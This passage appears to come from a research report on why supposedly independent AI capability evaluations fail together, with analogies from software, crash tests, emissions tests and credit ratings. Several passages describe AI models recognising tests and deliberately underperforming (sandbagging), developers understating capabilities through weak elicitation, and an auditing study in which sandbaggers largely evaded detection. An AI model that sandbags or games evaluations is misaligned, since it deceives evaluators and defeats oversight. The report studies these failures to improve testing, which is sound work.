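These comparisons hold the miss rate fixed, which favors the independent evaluators. There may not be four good ones, and developers who all use the best one available might get a much lower miss rate. A lower miss rate matters a great deal if one miss is enough for harm, but surprisingly little if the worry is that every evaluation misses the capability. Four independent evaluators who each miss it half the time will all miss it with probability 0.0625, still lower than 0.08. But they would let at least one model through 94 percent of the time, so nobody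 would want to rely on them to clear a particular model.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyze a similar trade-off for computer programs. Two teams write programs for the same job, and testers then remove the faults they find. If the testers use one set of tests for both programs, any fault those tests cannot reveal stays in whichever program has it. Popov and Littlewood prove that, for programs written by the same method, a common set of tests makes joint failure more likely on average than two independently chosen sets of the same length. The difference depends on how much the sets vary in how well they expose a given fault. AI developers are in a similar position if they add safeguards only against the abilities that a test reveals.

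But if tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, Popov and Littlewood would have the testers combine their tests and run each program on all of them. This makes the programs more alike, but it also removes more faults, so both programs fail together less often. Biology questions that need rare expertise to write may fit this case, but hacking exercises that run for hours on expensive computers fit it less well.

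### What repeated runs can rule out

Evaluators often give a model many attempts at a task, and a long series of failures looks convincing. If a model succeeds on a fraction r of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no success in n attempts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

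because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. For more than about 30 attempts this is close to 3/n, a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember when an operation had not yet gone badly wrong.

The bound falls slowly as the number of failed attempts grows. If a model failed all eight attempts, the number Anthropic allowed in its biology tests with Dyno, its success rate could still be as high as 31 percent. After a hundred failures, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to none of the 520 harmful requests in a benchmark could still do so up to 0.57 percent of the time, or about once in 174 requests. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi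 checked published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

Similar attempts also provide less information than different ones. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and Kaur applies the same correction to these prompts as to correlated evaluators. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a set of 520 provides about as much information as 150 independent prompts. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made only one attempt.

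All of this concerns *sampling error*, the chance that a model which sometimes succeeds happened to fail in every attempt the evaluator observed. More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce *method error*, a flaw in the test that stops the model from succeeding or the evaluator from noticing that it has. If the software cuts off every attempt halfway through, the success rate under that software is zero no matter how many runs there are. Kaur stresses that a measured rate depends on the elicitation and the scoring as well as on the model. Without some assumption that links the test to real use, a clean result sets no limit on the model's success rate in real use.

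This is why the upper bound on a success rate does not contradict Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that tests never set an upper bound on ability. The statistical bound applies to how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test. Medical researchers make a similar distinction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report that a drug caused no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

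In the common-shock model, extra runs can reduce q but not γ, so they make an evaluator's misses rarer but more likely to affect every model it tests. If the shared evaluator of the four models ran its tests so many times that q fell to zero, its miss rate would drop only from 0.10 to 0.08. The chance of missing all four would stay at 0.08, and every remaining miss would be a common-cause failure.

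### How much agreement should reassure

Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and the evaluators never raise false alarms. One clean result from an evaluator with a miss rate of 0.10 lowers the probability of the capability from 50 percent to about 9.1 percent. Three more clean results from independent evaluators of the same quality would lower it to 0.01 percent. If the four evaluators depend on one method, and the beta factor is 0.8, those three results would lower it only to 7.4 percent.

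Adding a hundred evaluators who use that method would leave the figure at 7.4 percent, because the shared fault would make them all fail together. A second evaluator who was fully independent of the first would lower it to about 1 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove more generally that in this model no number of evaluators can push the chance of a joint miss below γ, so one evaluator who does not share the fault can be worth more than any number who do. They concede that none of the arrangements they study quite achieves full independence.

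The same arithmetic applies to competitors. Suppose four developers' models are so similar that either all of them have the capability or none does. Four clean results from one shared evaluator again leave a 7.4 percent probability that the models have it. A developer therefore adds little to its own claim by pointing out that its rivals' models also had clean results on the same test, unless the test has detected the capability in another model.

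Kohli's nine judges illustrate how misleading unanimity can be. They all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed. The actual error rate of about 9 percent is hundreds of times higher than a reader who assumed independence would expect.

The model itself can also be the common source of error, if it recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Kaur argues that all the evaluators' prompts and graders together can then reveal only the capabilities that the model shows under its single policy for tests.

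### False alarms

The same probability model applies to false alarms. Suppose that none of the four developers' models has the capability, that the evaluator wrongly reports it in any given model 10 percent of the time, and that the beta factor is again 0.8. The shared fault might be an automatic grader that accepts biological designs that would never work. The probability of at least one false alarm is then 0.16, compared with 0.34 for independent evaluators, and the probability of false alarms about all four models is 0.08, compared with 0.0001.

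An isolated false alarm is fairly easy to recognise. If separate evaluators test four similar models and only one reports a dangerous capability, that is a reason to look for a mistake. A fault in a shared grader affects all four results, so none stands out, and the error could be mistaken for a general advance in AI capabilities. But four developers would then be looking for the error instead of one, so a shared false alarm is likely to be disruptive but resolved quickly.

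Independence between evaluators can also increase false alarms. A cautious developer might decide to act if any one of four evaluators reports a capability. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and their errors are independent, the developer would get at least one false alarm for about 19 percent of harmless models. With a beta factor of 0.8, the figure would be about 8 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that their own model counts only missed faults and so will always favour more auditing, which means that an evaluator that raised the alarm about every AI model would count as perfect.

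### Hard cases

The common-shock model assumes that evaluators who share nothing make independent errors. Software research in the 1980s showed why this is too optimistic. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, which would then vote on each answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) worked out when such versions would fail independently.

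They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose versions would fail on it. On any one input, two versions picked at random do fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But some inputs are harder than others, and averaging over all of them gives

Pr(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. Teams that never speak to each other will therefore write programs that fail together more often than independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson soon found in an experiment.

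The same argument applies to evaluators, with capabilities in place of inputs. Suppose each evaluator misses a capability 82 percent of the time if it is among the hardest tenth and 2 percent of the time otherwise. The average miss rate is again 0.10. The probability that four evaluators with no staff, tools or tasks in common all miss a capability is then 0.045, about 450 times the probability if their errors were independent and more than half the probability produced by the shared fault in the example of the four models.

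Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each gets its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

Pr(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance can be negative, and then the two methods do better than independent ones. Suppose half of all dangerous capabilities are in hacking and half in biology. One evaluator misses 18 percent of the hacking capabilities and 2 percent of the biological ones, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10 percent overall, but both miss the same capability only 0.36 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. Popov and Littlewood doubt that the covariance is often negative in practice. Even so, the result is a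 reason to choose a second evaluator with different strengths over one that is merely a separate organisation.

There is some evidence that separate AI systems fail together in this way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often pairs of AI agents failed on the same tasks. In one comparison, both agents failed on 36.3 percent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. The correlation was weakest, though still strong, between agents that used different vendors' models and never saw each other's work. Those agents may have failed together because some tasks were hard, or because the vendors trained their models in similar ways.

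Kohli tried to separate these explanations by comparing the judges with simulated ones whose errors were independent given each item's difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main set of items. But Kohli inferred difficulty from how much a hundred human readers disagreed about each item, and different items may be hard for models.

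### Numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured γ, q or the beta factor for the organisations that test AI models. The 0.8 in the four-model example is an illustration, and values from other sources vary widely. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the beta factors expected under IEC 61508 are roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. They get 0.46 by fitting the common-shock model to Kohli's judges, and assume 0.90 for an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits. The table shows what some of these values would mean for the four developers, with the miss rate still at 0.10.

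| Beta factor | At least one model missed | All four missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 34% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 0.46 | 24% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a beta factor of 0.05 makes missing all four about 50 times as likely, while barely changing the chance of at least one miss. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that sharing makes a joint miss much more likely. The size of the benefit from sharing is much less certain.

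The common-shock model also assumes that a shared fault affects every model, when real faults may spare some. For example, software that stops long attempts would affect a fast model less. Engineers have a more flexible version, the *alpha-factor model*, with a separate number for the share of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. These numbers are hard to obtain even for well-studied machinery. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together.

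Comparing evaluators two at a time would not fill the gap. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that two different explanations fit a miss rate of 0.10 and a correlation of about 0.44. In one, a shared fault fools every reviewer 4.6 percent of the time, while in the other there is no shared fault, but some faults are harder to catch than others. Both predict that two reviewers will miss the same fault 4.94 percent of the time. With nine reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is 4.64 percent under the first explanation and 0.94 percent under the second. A study would therefore need at least three evaluators, all testing models whose abilities were already known. Even three might not be enough to distinguish a rare shared fault from no shared fault.

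## How supposedly separate checks and shared tests failed in other fields

Nobody has counted how often AI evaluators miss the same capability, but researchers have counted joint failures among computer programs, cars and bond ratings. Testing exposed some of these shared mistakes within a summer, while others emerged only after more than a decade of use.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. The method depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

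Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Twenty-seven students each produced a version that passed 200 random tests. Each version had a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

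Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Even a pair from different universities, one from Virginia and one from Irvine, failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

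The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe were mathematical mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program had to use. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the job were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are hard for everyone.

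About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may also be because compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings, which leaves the shared faults behind. If so, testing each program harder would make failures rarer but raise the beta factor.

The programs were short, the programmers were students, and there was only one problem to solve. But the student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. They advised copying hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and then change the design, rather than trusting that separate teams will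 make different mistakes.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 models, run through five agent systems, with three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts at the same specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the excess, because one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for roughly three-quarters of the expected figure. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

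Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages and from different agent systems made this mistake. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of imperfect programs from different agent systems, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

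Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. But the one very bad program contributed more than half of the average of 387, and a majority can easily outvote a single bad program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

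Both experiments needed a trusted reference to reveal the shared mistakes. If the reference program had contained the same error as the others, nobody would have counted it. The experiments also needed failures common enough to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be reliable enough for lives to depend on it, failures are too rare for an experiment to establish that separate versions fail independently.

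### Cars designed for the same crash test

The 27 students made the same mistakes because they found the same things hard, whereas competing carmakers shared a weakness because they were all designing for the same tests.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, introduced its *moderate overlap* test in 1995. In this test, a car travels at 40 miles per hour and 40 percent of its front hits a deformable barrier. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) cites research which found that drivers of cars rated "good" had 74 percent lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated "poor". Carmakers improved their designs until nearly every new model was rated good.

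People still died in those cars. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) describes a 2009 study of crashes involving vehicles with good ratings. In nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats, only a small part of the car's front end had hit anything. This can happen when a car clips a tree or the corner of an oncoming vehicle, and the force then bypasses most of the structure built to absorb it. In 2012 IIHS added a *small overlap* test, in which a quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed.

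IIHS began with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars because such models usually get new safety features first. According to Insurance Journal (2012), two earned a good rating, one was acceptable, four were marginal and four were poor (an Audi, a Mercedes-Benz and two Lexus models). IIHS president Adrian Lund said most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the existing tests. Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash* adds that Volvo, whose S60 had the strongest structure of the 11, had run its own similar test since the late 1980s. That extra test may explain why the S60 lacked the common weakness, but one car is weak evidence, and the Acura TL also did well.

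Designs then changed quickly. For 2013, 13 models at first qualified for the IIHS award that required a good or acceptable result in the new test. IIHS's *Safety gains ground* (2014) reports that 39 models had an award with that requirement by December 2013, and 71 did a year later. Honda strengthened the front and the door frame of its CR-V, and its rating rose from marginal to good. In 2012 the structure had pushed more than a foot into the driver's space, but in the redesigned model it pushed in at most five inches.

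Carmakers had a commercial reason to act. Cicchino, who worked for IIHS, surveyed Volvo dealers and found that 158 dealerships sold 267 S60s in the week before the results and 376 in the week after. The data cover only two weeks, but sales of other Volvo models didn't rise nearly as much.

The new test also had a gap. It covered only the driver's side, since every car has a driver. In 2016 IIHS ran passenger-side crashes on seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's side.

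IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, so this wasn't quite cheating. But engineers couldn't reliably detect the difference by inspection. When they removed the bumper covers, only two of the seven SUVs looked different on the two sides, and two that looked symmetrical also did substantially worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the side that IIHS tested.

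IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the models, and both did well. IIHS explains that carmakers design many models for sale around the world, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. Testers in different countries had therefore checked both sides between them without planning to. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so no tester elsewhere had been checking the passenger's side.

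IIHS added a passenger-side version in 2017. By 2023, nearly every car it tested was rated good on both sides. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) estimates that drivers of cars rated good in the driver-side test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. That figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger.

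### Emissions that fell mainly in the laboratory

European carmakers also shared a test, and their official results kept improving while their cars improved much less on the road. Until 2017, the official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions came from the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds that regulators had last amended in the 1990s.

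The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared these figures with the fuel drivers actually used. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) covers about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, with data from fuel cards, company fleets, motoring magazines and a German website where drivers log their fuel. Driving styles vary a lot, but the differences largely average out over thousands of cars. Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but Tietge and colleagues assume that this bias stays constant, so it should not affect the trend.

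In 2001, new cars emitted about 8 percent more CO2 on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39 percent, and it had grown in every data source. In an earlier analysis, the gap grew faster after 2007, about when the EU was preparing binding limits based on the official figures. Tietge and colleagues also report that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

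Much of this was legal. The old procedure left manufacturers some freedom in how they prepared a car and set the resistance of the rollers, and every manufacturer had a reason to use that freedom. Some technologies also save more fuel in a gentle laboratory cycle than in traffic. Neither of these causes requires a car to behave differently because somebody is testing it.

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing a *defeat device* in its diesel cars. This was software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. The scandal mostly concerned nitrogen oxides, a different measurement from the CO2 gap. Clean Energy Wire (2024) traces its exposure to work by ICCT, in which testers drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, so the software did not recognise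 a test.

Cheating by Volkswagen cannot explain a gap that grew across the industry for 15 years. Regulators can punish a company that installs a defeat device, but they can only address legal tuning by changing the test or the incentive.

The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. *ICCT* (newmobility.news, 2024) reports that, among cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 33 percent under the old procedure and 8 percent under the new one. The gap then began to grow again. To measure it better, the EU required new cars from 2021 to carry meters that record fuel use. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars. They found a gap of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. Drivers' own logs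 gave a smaller gap of 11 to 12 percent, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting about five times their official figure on average in 2023, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. The table compares official progress with estimated progress on the road. The road figure in the first row combines Tietge and colleagues' gaps with the official averages, and the other rows come from Díaz and colleagues.

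| New cars | Change in official CO2 | Change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2001–2017 | −30% | about −10% |
| All cars, 2018–2023 | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018–2023 | −16% | −1% |

A better test therefore reduced the error but left manufacturers with an incentive to tune their cars to the test. Two other remedies address that incentive. The first is independent checks on cars already in use. In an ICCT press release carried by Brave New Europe (*ICCT*), Uwe Tietge credits such checks with keeping the gap much smaller in the United States. EU law now requires national authorities to check cars in use too. The second is a correction to the targets. EU law requires the European Commission to assess a mechanism that would adjust a manufacturer's results if its cars' gap grew, so that it would gain nothing by tuning them to the test.

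### Rating agencies that the issuer could choose among

Before 2008, investors who bought securities backed by American mortgages relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rival companies with their own staff and models. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers called *tranches*. Losses fell first on the lowest tranche, so the top one could earn the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the mortgages were risky. Banks then pooled the lower tranches into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which also had AAA tranches.

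The safety of the top layer depends on how often loans default together, just as the value of a second evaluator depends on how often both miss the same capability. The agencies got this badly wrong. They had estimated the risks mostly from years when house prices rose. When prices fell nationwide, borrowers everywhere defaulted together.

The agencies had therefore underestimated a common cause, and they shared this error because they relied on similar history and similar assumptions about house prices. An investor who saw a AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P had learned little more than one who saw it from only one of them.

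The bank that issued a security chose and paid the agency that rated it. It could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, a practice called *ratings shopping*. This does more damage than a lack of independence, and independent evaluators protect the public only if someone other than the seller decides whose results count. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsound security, and their errors are independent. If investors insist on all three approvals, the chance that the security is approved is 0.1 percent. If the bank needs only one approval and can keep the refusals private, the chance is 27 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent with a single agency.

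Economists disagree about how much of the failure was due to shopping. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied CDOs backed by other securities and found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. This fits with shopping, since a bank that found only one generous agency would use only that one. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them, which is harder to explain by shopping. They also found that an agency tended to raise its ratings above what its own model implied when its rival's assumptions were more lenient, which they call *catering*. If they are right, competition made the agencies' judgements more alike, in the direction the banks wanted.

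The mistake in the ratings came to light when borrowers stopped paying. On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages, and S&P announced the same day that it might downgrade 612. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Reforms only partly fixed the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an office to supervise the rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission made issuers share their data with rating agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could also publish ratings. The Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, which would have directly stopped issuers from shopping for favorable ratings. The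 board was never created, and issuers still mostly choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

AI evaluators are most like the student programmers in how they might fail together, because they are separate groups attempting the same difficult task, often with similar training. Ghanem (2026) makes a related point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about AI systems that write and check software. A widely used engineering standard treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations could meet this standard and still share blind spots if they use the same AI model, or different models trained on much the same data. Evaluators who use AI to write tasks or grade transcripts have this problem too. Ghanem would measure independence for each pair of builder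 and checker by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted.

The car tests are a closer match for the way developers respond to a well-known evaluation, except that carmakers want high scores, while a low score helps a developer claim that its model lacks a capability. The developer could get a low score by removing from training only the material that the known tests cover, or by not trying hard to elicit the capability. As with the SUVs that were strong on one side, the result would be accurate for the test but a poor guide to the model's abilities in closely related areas.

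Ratings shopping is also possible in AI testing, although the pressure to do it is weaker. A bank could hardly sell these securities without a rating, whereas most developers can release a model without an outside evaluator's approval. But a developer can choose which evaluators to invite and often what to publish. Readers of a system card can see which evaluators took part, but usually not whether others were turned away or declined the terms.

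The comparison no longer holds when the thing being tested can recognise a test by itself. Cars with defeat devices changed their behaviour during tests, but only because engineers had programmed a rule for them to follow. The rule stopped working when testers drove the cars on the road, and investigators could look for it in the software. An AI model may recognise a test by reasoning from cues that nobody listed, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Making the test more realistic may not prevent this if the model is also better at detecting the remaining differences between the test and real use.

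AI developers can respond to a gap in testing faster than carmakers could. IIHS introduced its small overlap test 17 years after its first frontal test, and even after carmakers redesigned their cars, millions of the old ones stayed on the road. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours of learning that a test missed a dangerous capability, but not if it has published the weights.

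But the developer first has to learn that the tests missed something. IIHS had records of real crashes, ICCT had fuel logs from more than a million cars, and mortgage investors could see borrowers falling behind. In each case the evidence arrived in many small pieces, even if people were slow to act on it. AI developers get similar evidence about hacking, because users try released models on real software every day and some publish what the models can do. Developers get almost no such evidence about biological weapons, because few people would try to make one and those who did would hide it. The first clear evidence that several developers' tests had missed the capability could be an attack.

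## Experiments on how AI tests miss capabilities

Researchers can test a model twice, changing one condition, to check for missed capabilities without waiting for an attack. If the model fails the first time and succeeds the second, the first test missed a capability. The cause of a miss matters as much as its size, because a restriction that every evaluator imposes lowers every developer's scores, while a quirk of one model family affects only its developer.

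### Computing budget and number of attempts

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. To save money, evaluators limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. This limit used to make little difference, because most models got stuck long before they reached it.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026) reports tests in which AISI and the testing company Irregular each ran their own private hacking tasks on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved by every model until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

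AISI's success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size costs more than the last. Still, an attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most attackers could afford. Evaluators have to pay for many attempts, but at $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

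AISI later expressed the effect in hours of human work. It defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) puts the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer who tested with 2.5 million tokens could therefore report in good faith, but incorrectly, that its model can't do hacking tasks that take a skilled person a day.

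A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The 14-hour estimate is rough because it is partly an extrapolation: the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours. In May 2026, AISI also reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The tasks are therefore too easy to show how much a larger token budget would help these models.

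McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the score at the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (percentage points) |
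|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. The hacking evidence is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens.

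None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The lack of any real gain on HealthBench fits this. If AISI is right, low token limits undermine claims about hacking more than claims about biology.

Scores also depend on how many answers a model can submit. Repeated submissions added about 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't. Hackers get this feedback anyway, since an exploit either works or fails, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may have to finish an experiment to get it.

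McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last submission. An evaluator who allows only one answer may therefore miss a capability the model has, but crediting the best of many guesses may raise a false alarm if a real user couldn't have told which guess was right.

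Several short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among separate attempts and found that this worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks such as hacking, where the model has to build on its earlier steps.

A low token limit is close to a pure common cause of missed capabilities. It held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI and Irregular found the same effect with different tasks. Newer models generally gained more from a higher limit, so a low limit that everyone uses hides the most capability in the strongest models. It also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of frontier progress was about 60 percent higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

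### Tools and agent software

To test a model on a long task, evaluators use software, often called a *scaffold*, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which better prompts, tools and scaffolds raised performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

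AISI also found that these methods often don't transfer well from one model or task to another, so the shortfall depends partly on which developer's models are being tested. A scaffold refined for months on one company's models may elicit less capability from a competitor's. A simple scaffold that suits no model especially well makes comparisons fairer but is likely to understate what every model can do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately chose a simple scaffold and described their results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

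Software settings can lower scores more generally. McFadyen and colleagues used the default method in Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, for summarising a model's earlier work when its memory fills up. If the summaries omit something important, models could score lower on long tasks in every evaluation that uses the default. They also capped the reasoning in each step at 16,000 tokens because other researchers had reported that scores on Humanity's Last Exam peak there, but the best cap for hacking might be different.

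Their setup also stopped a run when an AI judge decided that the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This saves money on runs that are making no progress. But if the judge overlooks a small correction, it ends a run that might have succeeded.

It is unclear how much of the gain from bigger budgets is due to the scaffold. AISI and Irregular both used scaffolds that helped models keep track of long tasks, and AISI couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the models' own. But AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the gain isn't due to the scaffold alone.

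Ordinary bugs can also hide a model's abilities. In October 2025, AISI warned that evaluators can't tell from a pass rate alone whether a bug interfered with the model, or whether better engineering would have helped it solve more tasks. AISI increasingly reads transcripts of the attempts for this reason.

### Sandbagging and further training

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can fail a test even when evaluators have a large budget and good tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can detect this. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The team could switch the underperformance off, which showed that the two models still had the ability. A second team had to identify which models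 were sandbagging.

The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

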